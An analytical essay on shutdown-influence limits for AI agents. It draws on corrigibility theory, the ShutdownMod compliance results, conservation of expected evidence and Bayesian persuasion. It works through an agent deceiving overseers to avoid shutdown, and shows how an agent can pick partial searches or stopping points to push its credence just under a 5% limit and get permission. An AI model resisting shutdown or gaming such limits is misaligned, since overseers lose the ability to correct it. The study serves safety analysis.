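# Riggable learning and AI agents that choose the evidence about their own influence on shutdown

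## The limit on influencing shutdown and the credence it is measured in

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, and chooses each action based on what it has learned so far. The people who run the agent, its overseers, usually want to keep the power to switch it off. One way to protect that power is a shutdown-influence limit, a rule that forbids the agent from doing anything that has more than a small probability of changing the overseers' decision about whether to switch it off.

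The obvious source for the probability is the agent's own beliefs, which change as the agent learns. An agent that can choose its tests, observations and questions therefore has some control over the probability that determines what it is allowed to do. Two bodies of theory help explain how much control it has. Ordinary probability theory restricts what a learner can expect its own future beliefs to be, and the theory of riggable learning describes when a learner's conduct can push the result of its learning in a chosen direction. No published work seems to have applied either theory directly to a shutdown limit, so conclusions about the limit are derived from these theories' results rather than taken from the literature.

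### Why an agent might have a stake in its own shutdown

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analyses the basic difficulty using a three-step model in which the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent maximises expected utility, which is the sum of the values it puts on possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Its designers give it one set of payoffs for the task and a separate payoff for shutting down after the button is pressed. Two theorems show that the agent will accept some loss to prevent the button press if the shutdown payoff is too low, and to cause it if the payoff is too high.

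As an invented example, suppose the task is worth 10 to the agent, the shutdown payoff is 4, and an agent that behaves openly has a 50% chance of staying on. Deception raises that chance to 80% but reduces the task's value to 9. Openness is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and deception is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8, so the agent deceives. Raising the shutdown payoff above about 7.3 removes this incentive. Above about 10.7, however, the agent gains from a different manipulation, which also reduces the task's value to 9 but cuts the chance of staying on to 20%. The safe range between those figures narrows as manipulation reduces the task's value by less. If manipulation doesn't reduce it at all, only a payoff of exactly 10 leaves the agent with no reason to influence its chance of shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls this a "knife edge" and expects designers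 to hit it rarely.

None of this proves that capable agents will resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent's goals may include respect for what humans want, in which case staying on need not serve its goals overall. Thorstad also notes that a request to stop is evidence that continuing would end very badly, and many agents would rather stop once they take it into account. Both points seem right as criticisms of the general inference from capability to resistance, but agents that care too little about human wishes or misread the evidence might still resist.

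Current systems mostly comply with orders to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted such orders into recorded work sessions and gave seven models a tool for checking that the order was genuine. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers. The highest overall rate for any one model in these three settings was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on the second benchmark, and it rose to 47.5% without the checking tool. In the developer conversations, 60.8% of the non-compliant replies came after the model had confirmed that the order was authentic. About a quarter of the non-compliant replies were labelled as putting the task first, but the labels record what the models wrote, which may not be why they carried on. The tests also measure only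 obedience to an order already given, whereas a shutdown-influence limit targets influence over whether the order ever comes, which is harder to observe.

### A duty with a tolerance

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) abandons the finely balanced payoff. Its agent may well prefer that nobody press the button, but it has duties not to interfere with the pressing and to comply if the button is pressed, and no amount of value elsewhere can outweigh those duties.

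The agent gives each option two scores. The first is the option's expected deontic weight, which measures how far the agent can expect to keep or break its duties by choosing it. The second is its expected value. The agent picks the option with the best expected deontic weight and uses expected value only to break ties. Decision theorists call this a lexicographic ordering, because words in a dictionary are likewise sorted by their first letter, and the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

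Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach a similar structure by a different argument. They start with an ordinary bonus for obeying the shutdown instruction. The bonus has to exceed anything the task could offer, so it has to grow with the number of tasks, which has no upper limit. An infinite bonus doesn't help, because the agent could then no longer tell a good obedient plan from a poor one. They therefore put obedience on a separate level above the task.

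Taken literally, a lexicographic duty forbids far too much. In a theorem in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), the first level of utility is the probability of safety minus 1, and the second is expected utility given safety. A plan whose probability of safety is higher by one in a billion therefore ranks above another plan, whatever the other would achieve. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot under a strict ban on killing might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee, because driving always carries some chance of killing a person.

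They think a shutdown duty largely escapes the problem, because "shut down when told" is a clear instruction whose consequences one can model. That is plausible for a duty to comply, but not for a duty not to influence the decision. Overseers decide partly on how the agent's work looks to them, and almost anything the agent does has some chance of changing that. D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, has the same worry about a ban on causing any harm: every action affects a great many later events, so it is unclear that such a ban would permit any activity. Under a limit of exactly zero, an agent could act only where it was certain of having no influence, and a sensible learner is almost never certain of that. But a duty that ruled out only interference the agent was certain to cause would let it run enormous risks, as Barrington observes of a similar duty not to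 kill.

Barrington's remedy is for the agent to round each option's expected deontic weight to the nearest multiple of some number n, which depends on the context, and to break ties by unrounded expected value. If one act of interference has a weight of −1 and n is 0.1, an action with a 4% chance of interfering has an expected weight of −0.04. This rounds to zero, so the agent may take the action if it is worth taking. At 10% the expected weight is −0.1, which does not round to zero, so the action ranks below any alternative that does. The rule therefore limits the chance of interference to 5%, which is half of n.

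Barrington rounds expectations rather than probabilities, so that a tiny chance of killing a billion people still counts when the same chance of killing one person rounds to zero. For a single yes-or-no duty with a fixed weight, a plain cap on the probability has nearly the same effect. The two methods differ when every option exceeds the cap. A rounding agent treats risks of 11% and 12% alike and takes the more valuable option, while an agent that merely ignores small probabilities must take the 11% risk, however much less valuable that option is. A limit on influencing shutdown can avoid such dilemmas if declining to act always complies with it. Measuring influence against what the overseers would have decided had the agent declined ensures this.

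A cap on each action also encourages the agent to spread its risk over many actions. Twenty independent actions that each have a 4% chance of changing the decision would all pass, but the chance that at least one changes it is about 56%. Barrington suggests making the rounding finer as the agent uses up risk, which prevents this if the 4% figures are right.

Barrington suggests two ways to build the rule into a system. Trainers could punish a single system for taking an unacceptable risk even when the outcome was good. They could also divide the system into a maximizer, which searches for valuable plans, and a "vetoer", which must approve every plan before it is carried out and rejects those that risk too much. The maximizer learns in time to stop proposing plans that the vetoer would reject, but it might also learn how to get such plans accepted.

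Soares and colleagues had warned about this problem with penalties for deception. An agent with a reason to manipulate its programmers will search for methods that the penalty's definition of deception misses, and they thought it a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if one expects the search to fail. Barrington concedes that the agent will look for loopholes, and concludes that designers must specify the duty precisely and train the agent adequately to follow it. Thornley doubts that this is easy, because what counts as resisting shutdown depends on what humans want. An agent resists if it avoids an early shutdown by manipulating the user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user, although both affect what the user decides. A limit on influence itself ignores this distinction, which makes it simpler to state but much more restrictive.

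### Whose probability

A 5% limit on a probability is unclear unless we know whose probability it is. The same difficulty came up with an earlier version of Thornley's proposal to train agents that have no preference between a sooner and a later shutdown. That version included a principle called Timestep Dominance, which required the agent to prefer one option to another if it gave at least as much expected utility for every possible time of shutdown and more for at least one. In an online discussion, a commenter asked whose expectation this was. The commenter doubted that the agent's own beliefs would work, because they would make the principle harder to train in and might not be coherent. If the expectation were instead based on an idealised description of the environment, the agent would often be unsure whether one option dominated another.

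Thornley chose to measure the limit in the agent's own beliefs. Thornley replied that trainers can be confident the agent holds some of these beliefs, because it could not do well in training without them. One such belief is that resources spent resisting shutdown are no longer available for the task. If trainers present choices in which one option really does dominate, a capable agent will believe that it does.

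This is a good answer for beliefs as general as that one. It helps much less with a limit on influencing shutdown, which depends on a specific estimate about a new action and a particular group of overseers. Training won't have settled that estimate, and the agent will often have to investigate. Thornley's 2025 version needs no such estimate, because its agents behave as if they were certain that they could not affect the probability of shutdown at any moment.

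The agent's own probability is still the natural choice for the limit. The agent can only estimate the true chance that an action will sway the overseers. Someone else could make the estimate, but the agent is the one choosing between actions from minute to minute. At least one rule already in use works in roughly this way, because it depends on what the model itself believes. Anthropic's published guidance for its model Claude lists a few absolute prohibitions, including one on actions that clearly and substantially undermine the company's ability to oversee and correct advanced models. The prohibitions apply centrally to cases where Claude would break one knowingly and intentionally, or "thinks it quite likely" that an action would break one. Claude can always comply by refusing. The guidance gives no figure for "quite likely", but the phrase suggests a threshold well above 5%. Less certain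 cases are left to Claude's broader judgment.

### Credences and action X

An agent's credence in a claim is the probability, from 0 to 1, that it gives the claim. Its credence before it takes a piece of evidence into account is its prior, and its credence afterwards is its posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior = prior × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true) ÷ (overall probability of the evidence)

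Suppose an agent working under a shutdown-influence limit of 5% is considering a useful action X, such as archiving old log files to free storage that its task needs. The overseers sometimes read those logs, and something in them might lead them to shut the agent down, or reassure them enough to leave it on. The agent's credence that X would change their decision is 10%, so the limit forbids X for now.

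The agent can check whether anyone has opened the logs in the past month. Suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody has if X would change the decision, and a 30% chance if it wouldn't. Out of 1,000 situations like this one, X would change the decision in 100, and in 20 of those nobody has opened the logs. X would make no difference in the other 900, and in 630 of those nobody has opened the logs. So if the check shows no recent use, the agent is in one of 650 situations, and X would change the decision in 20 of them. Its credence that X would change the decision drops from 10% to 20/650, or about 3%, and the limit now permits X. If the check had shown recent use, the credence would have risen to 80/350, or about 23%.

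The check itself was proper, because the agent looked for relevant evidence and believed what that evidence supported. But the agent also wanted to do X, which gave it a reason to prefer whatever conduct was likely to leave its credence below 5%. It could arrive at a lower credence in three ways.

- It can choose what to learn. Many checks are available, and they differ in how likely they are to bring the credence just under the limit. The agent can pick among them, decide when to stop, or decline to look at all, which can matter because some permissions last only as long as the agent's uncertainty, as in a case Barrington describes involving a revolver.
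- It can change the fact. If the agent persuades the overseers to base their decision on a weekly summary, the old logs stop mattering to them. Its credence that archiving the logs would make a difference then falls, and the lower figure is accurate. The agent has already altered how the overseers decide, however, before the question of X even comes up.
- It can corrupt the way it makes the estimate. It might count the same reassuring evidence twice, drop the inconvenient part of its records, or adjust whatever component produces the number. The credence then falls even though the agent has learned nothing new about the logs and the overseers read them as often as before.

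## Conservation of expected evidence and the cap it puts on wrong permissions

The agent that wants to archive its old logs can choose which tests to run but not their results. Before it runs a test, the average of the posteriors that the possible results would produce, weighted by the probability of each result, always equals its prior. Yudkowsky (2007) named this theorem in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, although the mathematics is much older.

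For the proof, let H be the claim that action X would change the overseers' decision, and let E be one of two possible results of a test.

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

The first line uses the law of total probability, since H can be true either with E or without it. The second line rewrites each term using the definition of conditional probability. P(H given E) is the posterior from Bayes' rule after E, so the right-hand side is the weighted average of the two posteriors. A test with more possible results only adds more terms.

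In the log check described earlier, the agent has a 65% chance of finding no recent use, which would lower its credence to 20/650 (about 3%), and a 35% chance of finding some, which would raise it to 80/350 (about 23%). The average is 0.65 × 20/650 + 0.35 × 80/350 = 0.02 + 0.08, which is the 10% the agent started with. Finding no recent use is more likely, but it would move the credence less, by about 7 percentage points compared with about 13 for finding some.

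Yudkowsky illustrates a violation with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. The judges treated both fear and calm in prison as proof of the accused woman's guilt. If they expected to become more confident whatever they saw, they should have been more confident already, or else they were misreading one of the results. An agent makes the same mistake if its credence in H would fall whether it found that somebody had opened the logs or that nobody had.

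### Why no plan of testing shifts the average

An agent usually runs more than one test, and it can use each result to choose what to do next. Suppose it stops if the log check shows no recent use, and otherwise looks up who opened the logs. In 1,000 situations like this one, the logs have been opened in 350, and X would change the decision in 80 of those. Only an automatic backup program opened them in 5 of the 80 and in 135 of the other 270. If the agent finds that only the backup program opened the logs, its credence that X would change the decision drops to 5/140, or about 3.6%, and the limit permits X. Otherwise its credence rises to 75/210, or about 36%.

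The second test raises the agent's chance of getting permission from 65% to 79% but doesn't change the average credence, because 20, 5 and 75 still add up to 100 situations in 1,000. Whatever the agent has seen so far, its expected credence after the next test equals its current credence, so the average stays the same however many tests follow. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. A gambler's money in a series of fair bets is another example, since no system for choosing the bets makes the gambler richer on average.

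Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should expect a plan for gathering evidence to raise or lower their confidence in a fixed proposition on average. The agent can still make permission more likely, as the second test did, because permission depends on which side of 5% its credence lands, not on its average credence. But the theorem limits how often the agent can get permission and be wrong.

### The cap

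Take any policy, meaning a complete plan of what the agent does after every possible history, under which it does X only when its posterior is at most 5%. Consider one history that leads it to do X. The probability that this history occurs and X changes the overseers' decision is the probability of the history multiplied by the posterior at the end of it, so it is at most 5% of the probability of the history. Adding up all the histories that lead to X gives

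P(agent does X and X changes the decision) ≤ 0.05 × P(agent does X) ≤ 0.05

The argument holds regardless of how or why the agent chose its tests, even if it strongly wants to archive the logs and picks every test with that aim. In the two-step example, the agent does X in 790 of 1,000 situations and changes the decision in 25 of them, which is 2.5% of the total.

The closest published result concerns A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different users and compares how they do. Staff often watch the results as they come in and stop the test once they look good. Deng, Lu and Chen (2016), in *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain*, proved that posterior odds keep their ordinary meaning when tests are stopped this way. If the odds for a real difference are 9 to 1 when the test stops, the chance that there is no difference is one in ten, whatever stopping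 rule the staff used.

Their simulations also show that stopping as soon as the evidence reaches a threshold leads to a larger share of false findings. They ran 100,000 simulated tests of up to 100 observations each, half of them with a real effect, and counted an effect as found when the odds for it reached 9 to 1. When they looked only at the end, 3.7% of the effects they found were false. When they stopped as soon as the odds reached the threshold, 9% were false, just under the 10% that the threshold allows. An agent that stops testing the moment its credence reaches 5% should likewise expect to be wrong nearly as often as its threshold allows, whereas one that keeps investigating out of caution would usually be wrong much less often.

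The cap applies to a single decision about X, so small risks still add up over many decisions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tested a rule of the same form, which rejects any action whose posterior probability of harm exceeds a threshold. The simulated agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns, and too large a reward caused an explosion that ended the game. The rule prevented every explosion at low thresholds but allowed many at higher ones. At a threshold of 10%, explosions were common even under a rule that used the true probabilities, because the risk built up from turn to turn.

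### Testing until the credence is low enough

An agent refused permission at a credence of 10% could keep testing until its credence drops to 5%. But the martingale property means that random variation in the results is not certain to take it there, however long it tests.

Let p be the agent's prior that X would change the decision, let t be the lower credence it is aiming for, and let q be the probability that its credence ever gets down to t. The agent stops as soon as it does, and otherwise continues until it runs out of tests. It is easiest to follow its credence that X is harmless, which starts at 1 − p and is also a martingale, so that its average when the agent stops is still 1 − p. Where the agent has succeeded, this credence is at least 1 − t. Where it has failed, the credence is at least zero. The average is therefore at least q × (1 − t), which gives

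q ≤ (1 − p) / (1 − t)

The bound is the same for ten tests or ten million, so it also holds for an agent that never gives up.

The overseers probably care more about what happens if X really would change their decision. Among the cases in which the agent's credence gets down to t, the claim is true in a fraction of at most t. The probability that the agent succeeds and the claim is true is therefore at most t × q, and so at most t(1 − p)/(1 − t). Dividing by p, the prior probability that the claim is true, gives

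P(credence ever falls to t, given that the claim is true) ≤ t(1 − p) / (p(1 − t))

For a limit of 5%, the bounds are as follows.

| Credence before testing | Chance of ever reaching 5% | The same chance if X would change the decision | Chance of reaching 5% and X changing the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.7% | 47.4% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 84.2% | 21.1% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 52.6% | 5.3% | 2.6% |

These are upper limits, and most sets of tests fall short of them. Still, the first row is not very reassuring. An agent that starts at 10% may have a 95% chance of getting permission through its choice of tests, and may get it in nearly half of the cases in which X would in fact change the decision. The 5% cap holds only because the agent considered such cases rare to begin with. The bounds are much tighter for an agent that starts at 50%, which can get permission in at most about one in 19 such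 cases.

The second bound goes back to a result that Kerridge published in 1963 for hypotheses with equal priors. Fowlie (2021), in *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, extends it to unequal priors and stresses that it doesn't depend on the stopping rule. An experimenter who stops only on reaching the wrong answer may go on sampling forever. Bengio and colleagues use a closely related bound, which says that the credence in the true theory has at most a 50% chance of ever falling to half its starting value. For a fall from 10% to 5%, the formula above gives a slightly tighter bound of 47.4%.

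The cap also depends heavily on whose prior is used in the formula. Suppose the overseers agree with the agent about how likely each test result would be if X were harmless and if it were not, but initially thought there was a 30% chance that X would change their decision. By their estimate, the probability of a wrong permission could be as high as 30% × 47.4%, or about 14%, even though the agent kept to its 5% limit throughout.

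### The dispute over optional stopping

Statisticians have argued for decades about "optional stopping", which means using the data collected so far to decide when to stop. It invalidates ordinary significance tests. In these tests, researchers typically report an effect when the p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real effect, is below 5%. A researcher who checks after every observation and is willing to go on indefinitely is certain to get a p-value below 5% eventually, even if no effect exists. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) quotes the statistician I. J. Good's joke that a user of these tests can cheat by pretending to have a plane to catch, like a gambler who leaves the table while ahead, and that a Bayesian cannot.

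The classic exchange took place at a meeting in London in July 1959. In the opening lecture, printed in Savage, Bartlett and colleagues (1962), *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, the statistician L. J. Savage imagined an experimenter who finds 6 red-eyed flies in a sample of 100. The experimenter admits to having stopped there because the result seemed enough to overthrow a theory that only about 1% of flies have red eyes. Savage argued that this admission should not change what we infer from the flies. By Bayes' rule, the data affect the posterior only through their probability under each hypothesis, and the experimenter's determination to continue until the result seemed strong enough doesn't change the ratio of those probabilities.

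Peter Armitage agreed that posteriors ignore the stopping rule but thought this counted against them. Armitage suggested that a persistent experimenter could mislead a Bayesian too. Savage replied that sampling until the data justify an unjustifiable conclusion is as impossible as building a perpetual-motion machine, and gave the example of an urn that holds either three red balls and one black, or three black and one red. Savage draws balls with replacement, and wants the evidence to favour "mostly red" by more than 10 to 1. This requires three more red draws than black ones, which favours "mostly red" by 27 to 1. If the urn is in fact mostly black, the probability that Savage never reaches that lead, even with unlimited draws, is 26/27. The formula above gives a matching bound. With even odds at the start, success would lower the credence in "mostly black" to 1/28, and the formula limits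 the probability of that to at most 1/27 when the urn is mostly black.

Armitage had a harder case in mind, in which the unknown quantity could take any value. Suppose an experimenter wants to persuade a Bayesian that the quantity is positive when it is really negative. *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* records Savage's answer that the chance of making the odds ten times more favourable is at most one in ten, according to the Bayesian's own prior. But Savage conceded that if the quantity is only very slightly negative, a determined experimenter is almost sure to succeed. He saw no harm in this, because the Bayesian had been very confident from the start that the quantity was not so close to zero. D. R. Cox objected that such a prior partly prejudges the question.

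I. J. Good's joke and Armitage's worry are both fair, because they concern different guarantees. *Bayesian learning* (De Heide, 2021) separates several meanings of the claim that Bayesian methods can handle optional stopping. One is that the posterior is the same whatever the stopping rule, which *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves for any two rules that could have produced the same data. Another is calibration, meaning that a hypothesis is true in 5% of the cases where its posterior is 5%. A third is that the error rate stays low if a given hypothesis is true, which is close to what a significance test is supposed to offer. *A careful look at a commonly cited case of purported Bayesian p-hacking* (2026) also discusses the difference between these guarantees. In the standard example, the researcher is certain to reach the stopping point eventually, whatever the truth is.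 Reaching it is therefore no evidence about the truth and doesn't change the posterior, but the stopping rule does change how often misleading test results occur.

The 5% cap rests on calibration, which holds for averages over the agent's prior. The error rate for a particular hypothesis may not stay bounded. According to *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017), it does stay bounded under optional stopping if the hypothesis is "simple", meaning that it fixes the probability of every possible observation. The claim that X would change the overseers' decision is not simple, because X could do so in many ways, some of which would leave clearer traces than others.

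Suppose the agent's 10% credence consists of 9 percentage points for influence through logs the overseers read and 1 point for influence through another channel that none of its tests can detect. It runs a thorough test for influence through the logs, which never gives a false alarm, and finds nothing. Its credence drops to 1/91, or about 1.1%, and it archives the logs. Averaged over the cases where X would change the decision, the agent gets permission 10% of the time, well below the bound of 47.4%. But if the hidden channel exists, the agent is certain to get permission, just as Savage's experimenter was almost certain to succeed when the quantity was barely negative. Savage could reply that the Bayesian had thought this unlikely, but that seems less satisfactory for a shutdown limit, because the overseers face whichever case is true, and the forms of influence that are hardest to detect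 may not be the least common.

### Conclusions that no test can guarantee

*Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1996) shows that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian cannot design an experiment that is certain to make a hypothesis more probable. The most important condition is that the Bayesian's probabilities are countably additive, meaning the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. For a shutdown limit, this means that an agent whose credences meet the conditions can never find a test that is sure to lower its credence in H, since the same result applies to the negation of H.

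The condition matters because some theories of probability require additivity only for finite lists. In an invented example, the agent reads a positive whole number, n, from a record. If X is harmless, each n has probability 1/2ⁿ, and these probabilities add up to 1. If X would change the decision, each n has only 0.4 times that probability, so the total is 0.4. The remaining 0.6 belongs to the infinite set of numbers as a whole but to no single number in it. Whatever number the agent reads, Bayes' rule lowers its credence that X would change the decision from 10% to (0.1 × 0.4)/(0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9), or about 4.3%, so it knows in advance that reading the record will give it permission.

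Such a case can't arise when a test has finitely many possible results, because the two-line proof then needs only ordinary addition. A real agent reading a file of limited size faces a test of this kind. The danger is more likely to come from a mathematical convenience that statisticians sometimes use, which is to express ignorance about a quantity by treating every value on an endless scale as equally likely. No countably additive probability distribution can do that. Savage noted in 1959 that a finitely additive one can, but that such a uniform distribution doesn't really represent anybody's opinion. Designers who want the cap to hold should give the agent a countably additive prior.

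### What the cap depends on

The agent must use one prior throughout. The theorem averages the posteriors using the same probability distribution that produced them, so if the agent switches distributions halfway through, the theorem no longer ties its starting credence to its later ones. The distribution must also give the truth some probability for the cap to be much use in practice. Bengio and colleagues' guarantees require the true theory to have a prior above zero, and Savage remarked at the London meeting that people are often vague even about what the possibilities are. If an agent gives no weight to the way X would actually sway its overseers, no evidence will ever lead it to consider that possibility.

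The agent must also update on everything it has seen. Deng and colleagues warn that their theorem fails if the analyst drops some of the observations, or collects all the data and then picks the moment when they looked best. Their example is a team that keeps changing a feature and retesting it until one test comes out well, then judges the feature by that test alone. An agent that reran a noisy check until it got a reassuring answer would make the same mistake if it forgot the earlier runs or left them out of its calculation.

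Finally, the tests must not change the fact they test. Yudkowsky's statement is about a fixed proposition, and H in the proof stands for the same claim, with the same truth value, before and after the test. Reading a list of who opened the logs probably meets this condition. Asking the overseers which logs they rely on may not, because the question could lead them to rely on different ones.

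## Choosing tests that bring the credence just under the limit

Conservation of expected evidence fixes the probability-weighted average of an agent's possible posteriors but not how far apart they are. An agent that starts at 10% can run a test that leaves it at 9% or 11%, or one that leaves it at 0% or 100%, and the average is 10% in both cases. Since permission depends only on which side of 5% the credence lands, an agent that wants to do action X can improve its chances by choosing tests for how they spread its posteriors, even though every test is unbiased.

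### Two honest searches

Suppose the only thing in the old logs that could change the overseers' decision is an entry they have marked to come back to. The agent has a 10% credence that such an entry exists. If it does, it is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 files, and archiving the files would change the overseers' decision by keeping them from seeing it.

The agent could read all 1,000 files. This test is perfect, because the agent finds the entry whenever there is one. In 90% of cases the agent finds nothing, its credence drops to zero, and it archives the logs without affecting anybody's decision.

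The agent could also stop after 527 files. If the entry exists, this partial search has a 52.7% chance of finding it, and it never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 situations like this one, 900 have no marked entry, and in about 47 of the other 100 the entry is in a file the agent hasn't opened. So when the partial search finds nothing, the agent is in one of about 947 situations, and X would change the decision in about 47 of them. Its credence is just under 5%, so the limit permits X.

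| | Full search | Partial search |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the limit permits X | 90% | 94.7% |
| Credence when it does | 0% | 5% |
| Chance that the agent does X and changes the decision | 0% | 4.7% |

The partial search raises the chance of permission by 4.7 percentage points, and X changes the decision in all of those extra cases. This is because both searches always lead to permission when there is no marked entry, so the agent can gain more permissions only by missing entries that exist. The figures in the right-hand column also match the upper bounds that the martingale property sets for an agent starting at 10%, so no plan of honest testing could give such an agent a higher chance of permission.

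Nothing the agent believes at the end is wrong. It could truthfully tell the overseers that it had searched more than half of the logs, found nothing, and put the chance of influencing them at 5%. If it had stopped one file earlier, its credence would still have been slightly above the limit.

### Which agents prefer the weaker test

Let V be the value of X to the agent, and let c be what the agent loses if X changes the overseers' decision. The full search is worth 0.9V, and the partial search is worth 0.947V − 0.047c. The partial search is therefore worth 0.047(V − c) more, so the agent prefers it exactly when V is greater than c.

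Without the limit, an agent with V greater than c would archive the logs even if it knew that this would change the decision, so it uses its tests to satisfy the limit. If c is greater than V, the agent has its own reason to find out about the entry and reads all the files, at least when reading doesn't lower its payoff.

In *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases*, the economist Rabin (1995) works out nearly the same model for people with moral scruples. He compares two people who are considering something enjoyable that might harm others. One weighs their dislike of causing harm against the enjoyment. The other cares only about the enjoyment, but follows a rule against doing anything whose probability of harm is above a threshold. Rabin sets the threshold so that both people make the same choice at every fixed belief, then lets them pick any honest test at no cost.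 The person who weighs the harm picks the perfect test and never causes harm. The rule follower, if they start above the threshold, picks a test that leaves their credence either exactly at the threshold or at certainty that the act is harmful. For a starting credence of 10% and a threshold of 5%, Rabin's formulas give the same figures as the partial search.

The two agents differ more than those figures show. An agent that weighs the harm and sets its limit at 5% must think that changing the decision is 20 times as bad as X is good, because the two balance at a credence of 5% only if that is so. With c equal to 20V, the partial search, which the rule follower likes best, is worth 0.947V − 0.047 × 20V to this agent, which comes to zero. The full search is worth 0.9V.

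If developers test such an agent by stating a probability of influence and watching whether it acts, they can't tell Rabin's two characters apart, because the characters differ only when they choose what to learn. Rabin makes a similar point about economists' experiments, which tend to make the consequences for other people very clear. People who follow rules will look more considerate there than they are in ordinary life, where they are freer to choose what to find out. An evaluation with stated probabilities could likewise make a shutdown-influence limit look safer than it is.

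How often an agent gets permission isn't a reliable guide to how often it causes harm, either. In one of Rabin's examples, two people start with a credence just above a threshold of 50%. A free test shifts their credence slightly and brings it under the threshold one time in four. A perfect test costs 40% of what the act is worth. The rule follower takes the free test and acts a quarter of the time, while the person who weighs the harm takes the perfect test and acts half the time. Yet the rule follower causes harm in about one case in eight, and the other person never does. Rabin proves that, whatever the tests cost, the rule follower is always at least as likely to cause harm as the person who weighs it.

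### Reading the best test off a graph

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives a general method for finding the test that best serves whoever chooses it. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge will convict if the judge's estimate reaches 50%. The prosecutor decides what to investigate but must report the result in full.

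An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor gets more convictions with one that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge's credence that an incriminated defendant is guilty is then exactly 50%, so the judge convicts 60 people while knowing that only 30 of the 100 are guilty. The judge does this even knowing that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible, because convicting is still a reasonable response to the evidence.

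For the shutdown-influence limit, we can graph what the agent can expect to gain if it stops investigating at a given credence that X would change the decision. The horizontal axis is that credence, from 0% to 100%. Suppose first that the agent loses nothing by changing the decision, so c is zero. The graph is then a step, at V from 0% to 5% and at zero above that.

A test with two possible results moves the agent's credence to one of two values on the horizontal axis. The average of these values, weighted by their probabilities, is the starting credence. The test's expected value is the height, at the starting credence, of a straight line between the points on the graph above those two values. The best test is therefore the one whose line is highest at 10%.

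A string stretched tightly over the top of the graph traces that line. Mathematicians call it the concave envelope, the lowest curve that never dips below the graph and never bends upward. Here it is flat at V up to 5%, then runs straight down to zero at 100%. Its height at 10% is V × (1 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.05), or about 0.947V. The sloping part touches the graph at 5% and 100%, which are the posteriors that the best test produces. The full search corresponds to a lower line, from V at 0% to zero at 100%, with a height of 0.9V at 10%.

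It remains to find a test that produces those posteriors. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that one exists for any set of posteriors with the right average, and their proof shows how to build it:

P(result, given the claim) = (posterior after the result) × P(result) ÷ (prior)

For the result "nothing found" and the claim that X would change the decision, this gives 0.05 × 0.947 ÷ 0.10, or about 0.474. The test must therefore miss 47.4% of the dangerous cases and catch the other 52.6%, so the agent stops after 527 files.

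The graph also shows why the agent's attitude to interference matters. If c is above zero, the graph slopes downward between 0% and 5%, because the agent expects to lose more as its credence rises. While c is smaller than V, the string still touches the graph at 5%. Once c is larger than V, the corner at 5% falls below the straight line between the graph's ends, and the full search becomes the best test. At c = 20V, the sloping part reaches a height of zero at exactly 5%, so there is no longer a sudden drop and the limit forbids nothing that the agent would have wanted to do.

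A related graph describes a robot that doesn't know which of two tasks its owner wants. Cooking is worth 10 if the owner wants cooking, tidying is worth 6 if the owner wants tidying, and the wrong task is worth nothing. The graph plots the robot's expected value against its credence that the owner wants cooking, assuming it learns nothing more. It starts at 6, falls while tidying is still the better guess, and then climbs to 10. Because the graph bends only upward, a line between its ends lies above it. At a credence of 50%, guessing is worth 5 and learning the answer immediately is worth 8. This curvature gives the robot an incentive to learn, and more information never lowers its expected value.

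The line between the ends also rises toward cooking, since the robot gains more if cooking turns out to be the right task. That slope gives the robot an incentive to bias the answer if it can. An agent under the shutdown limit has a similar incentive because it gains from low credences, but it can't shift the average credence with honest tests of a fixed fact. It can still exploit the drop at 5%, where the graph doesn't bend upward and a weaker test can be worth more than a perfect one.

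### Persuading oneself

One of the stronger assumptions in *Bayesian Persuasion* is that whoever chooses the test can't hide or distort the result. A prosecutor might be tempted to hide or distort it when presenting it to the judge. The assumption is easier to accept for the agent, which both chooses the test and acts on the resulting credence, because an agent that updates on everything it has seen can't keep a result from itself.

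In the logs example, the agent gets a test of just the right strength by reading only some of the files. Many checks can't be divided like this, but the agent can still bring its credence very close to the limit by repeating a crude check and choosing when to stop. Suppose each check has a 60% chance of a reassuring result if X is harmless and a 40% chance if X would change the decision, and that the results are independent given which of these is true. Each reassuring result multiplies the odds of influence by two thirds, and each worrying one multiplies them by one and a half. Once the agent has had two more reassuring results than worrying ones, its credence has fallen from 10% to 4.7%.

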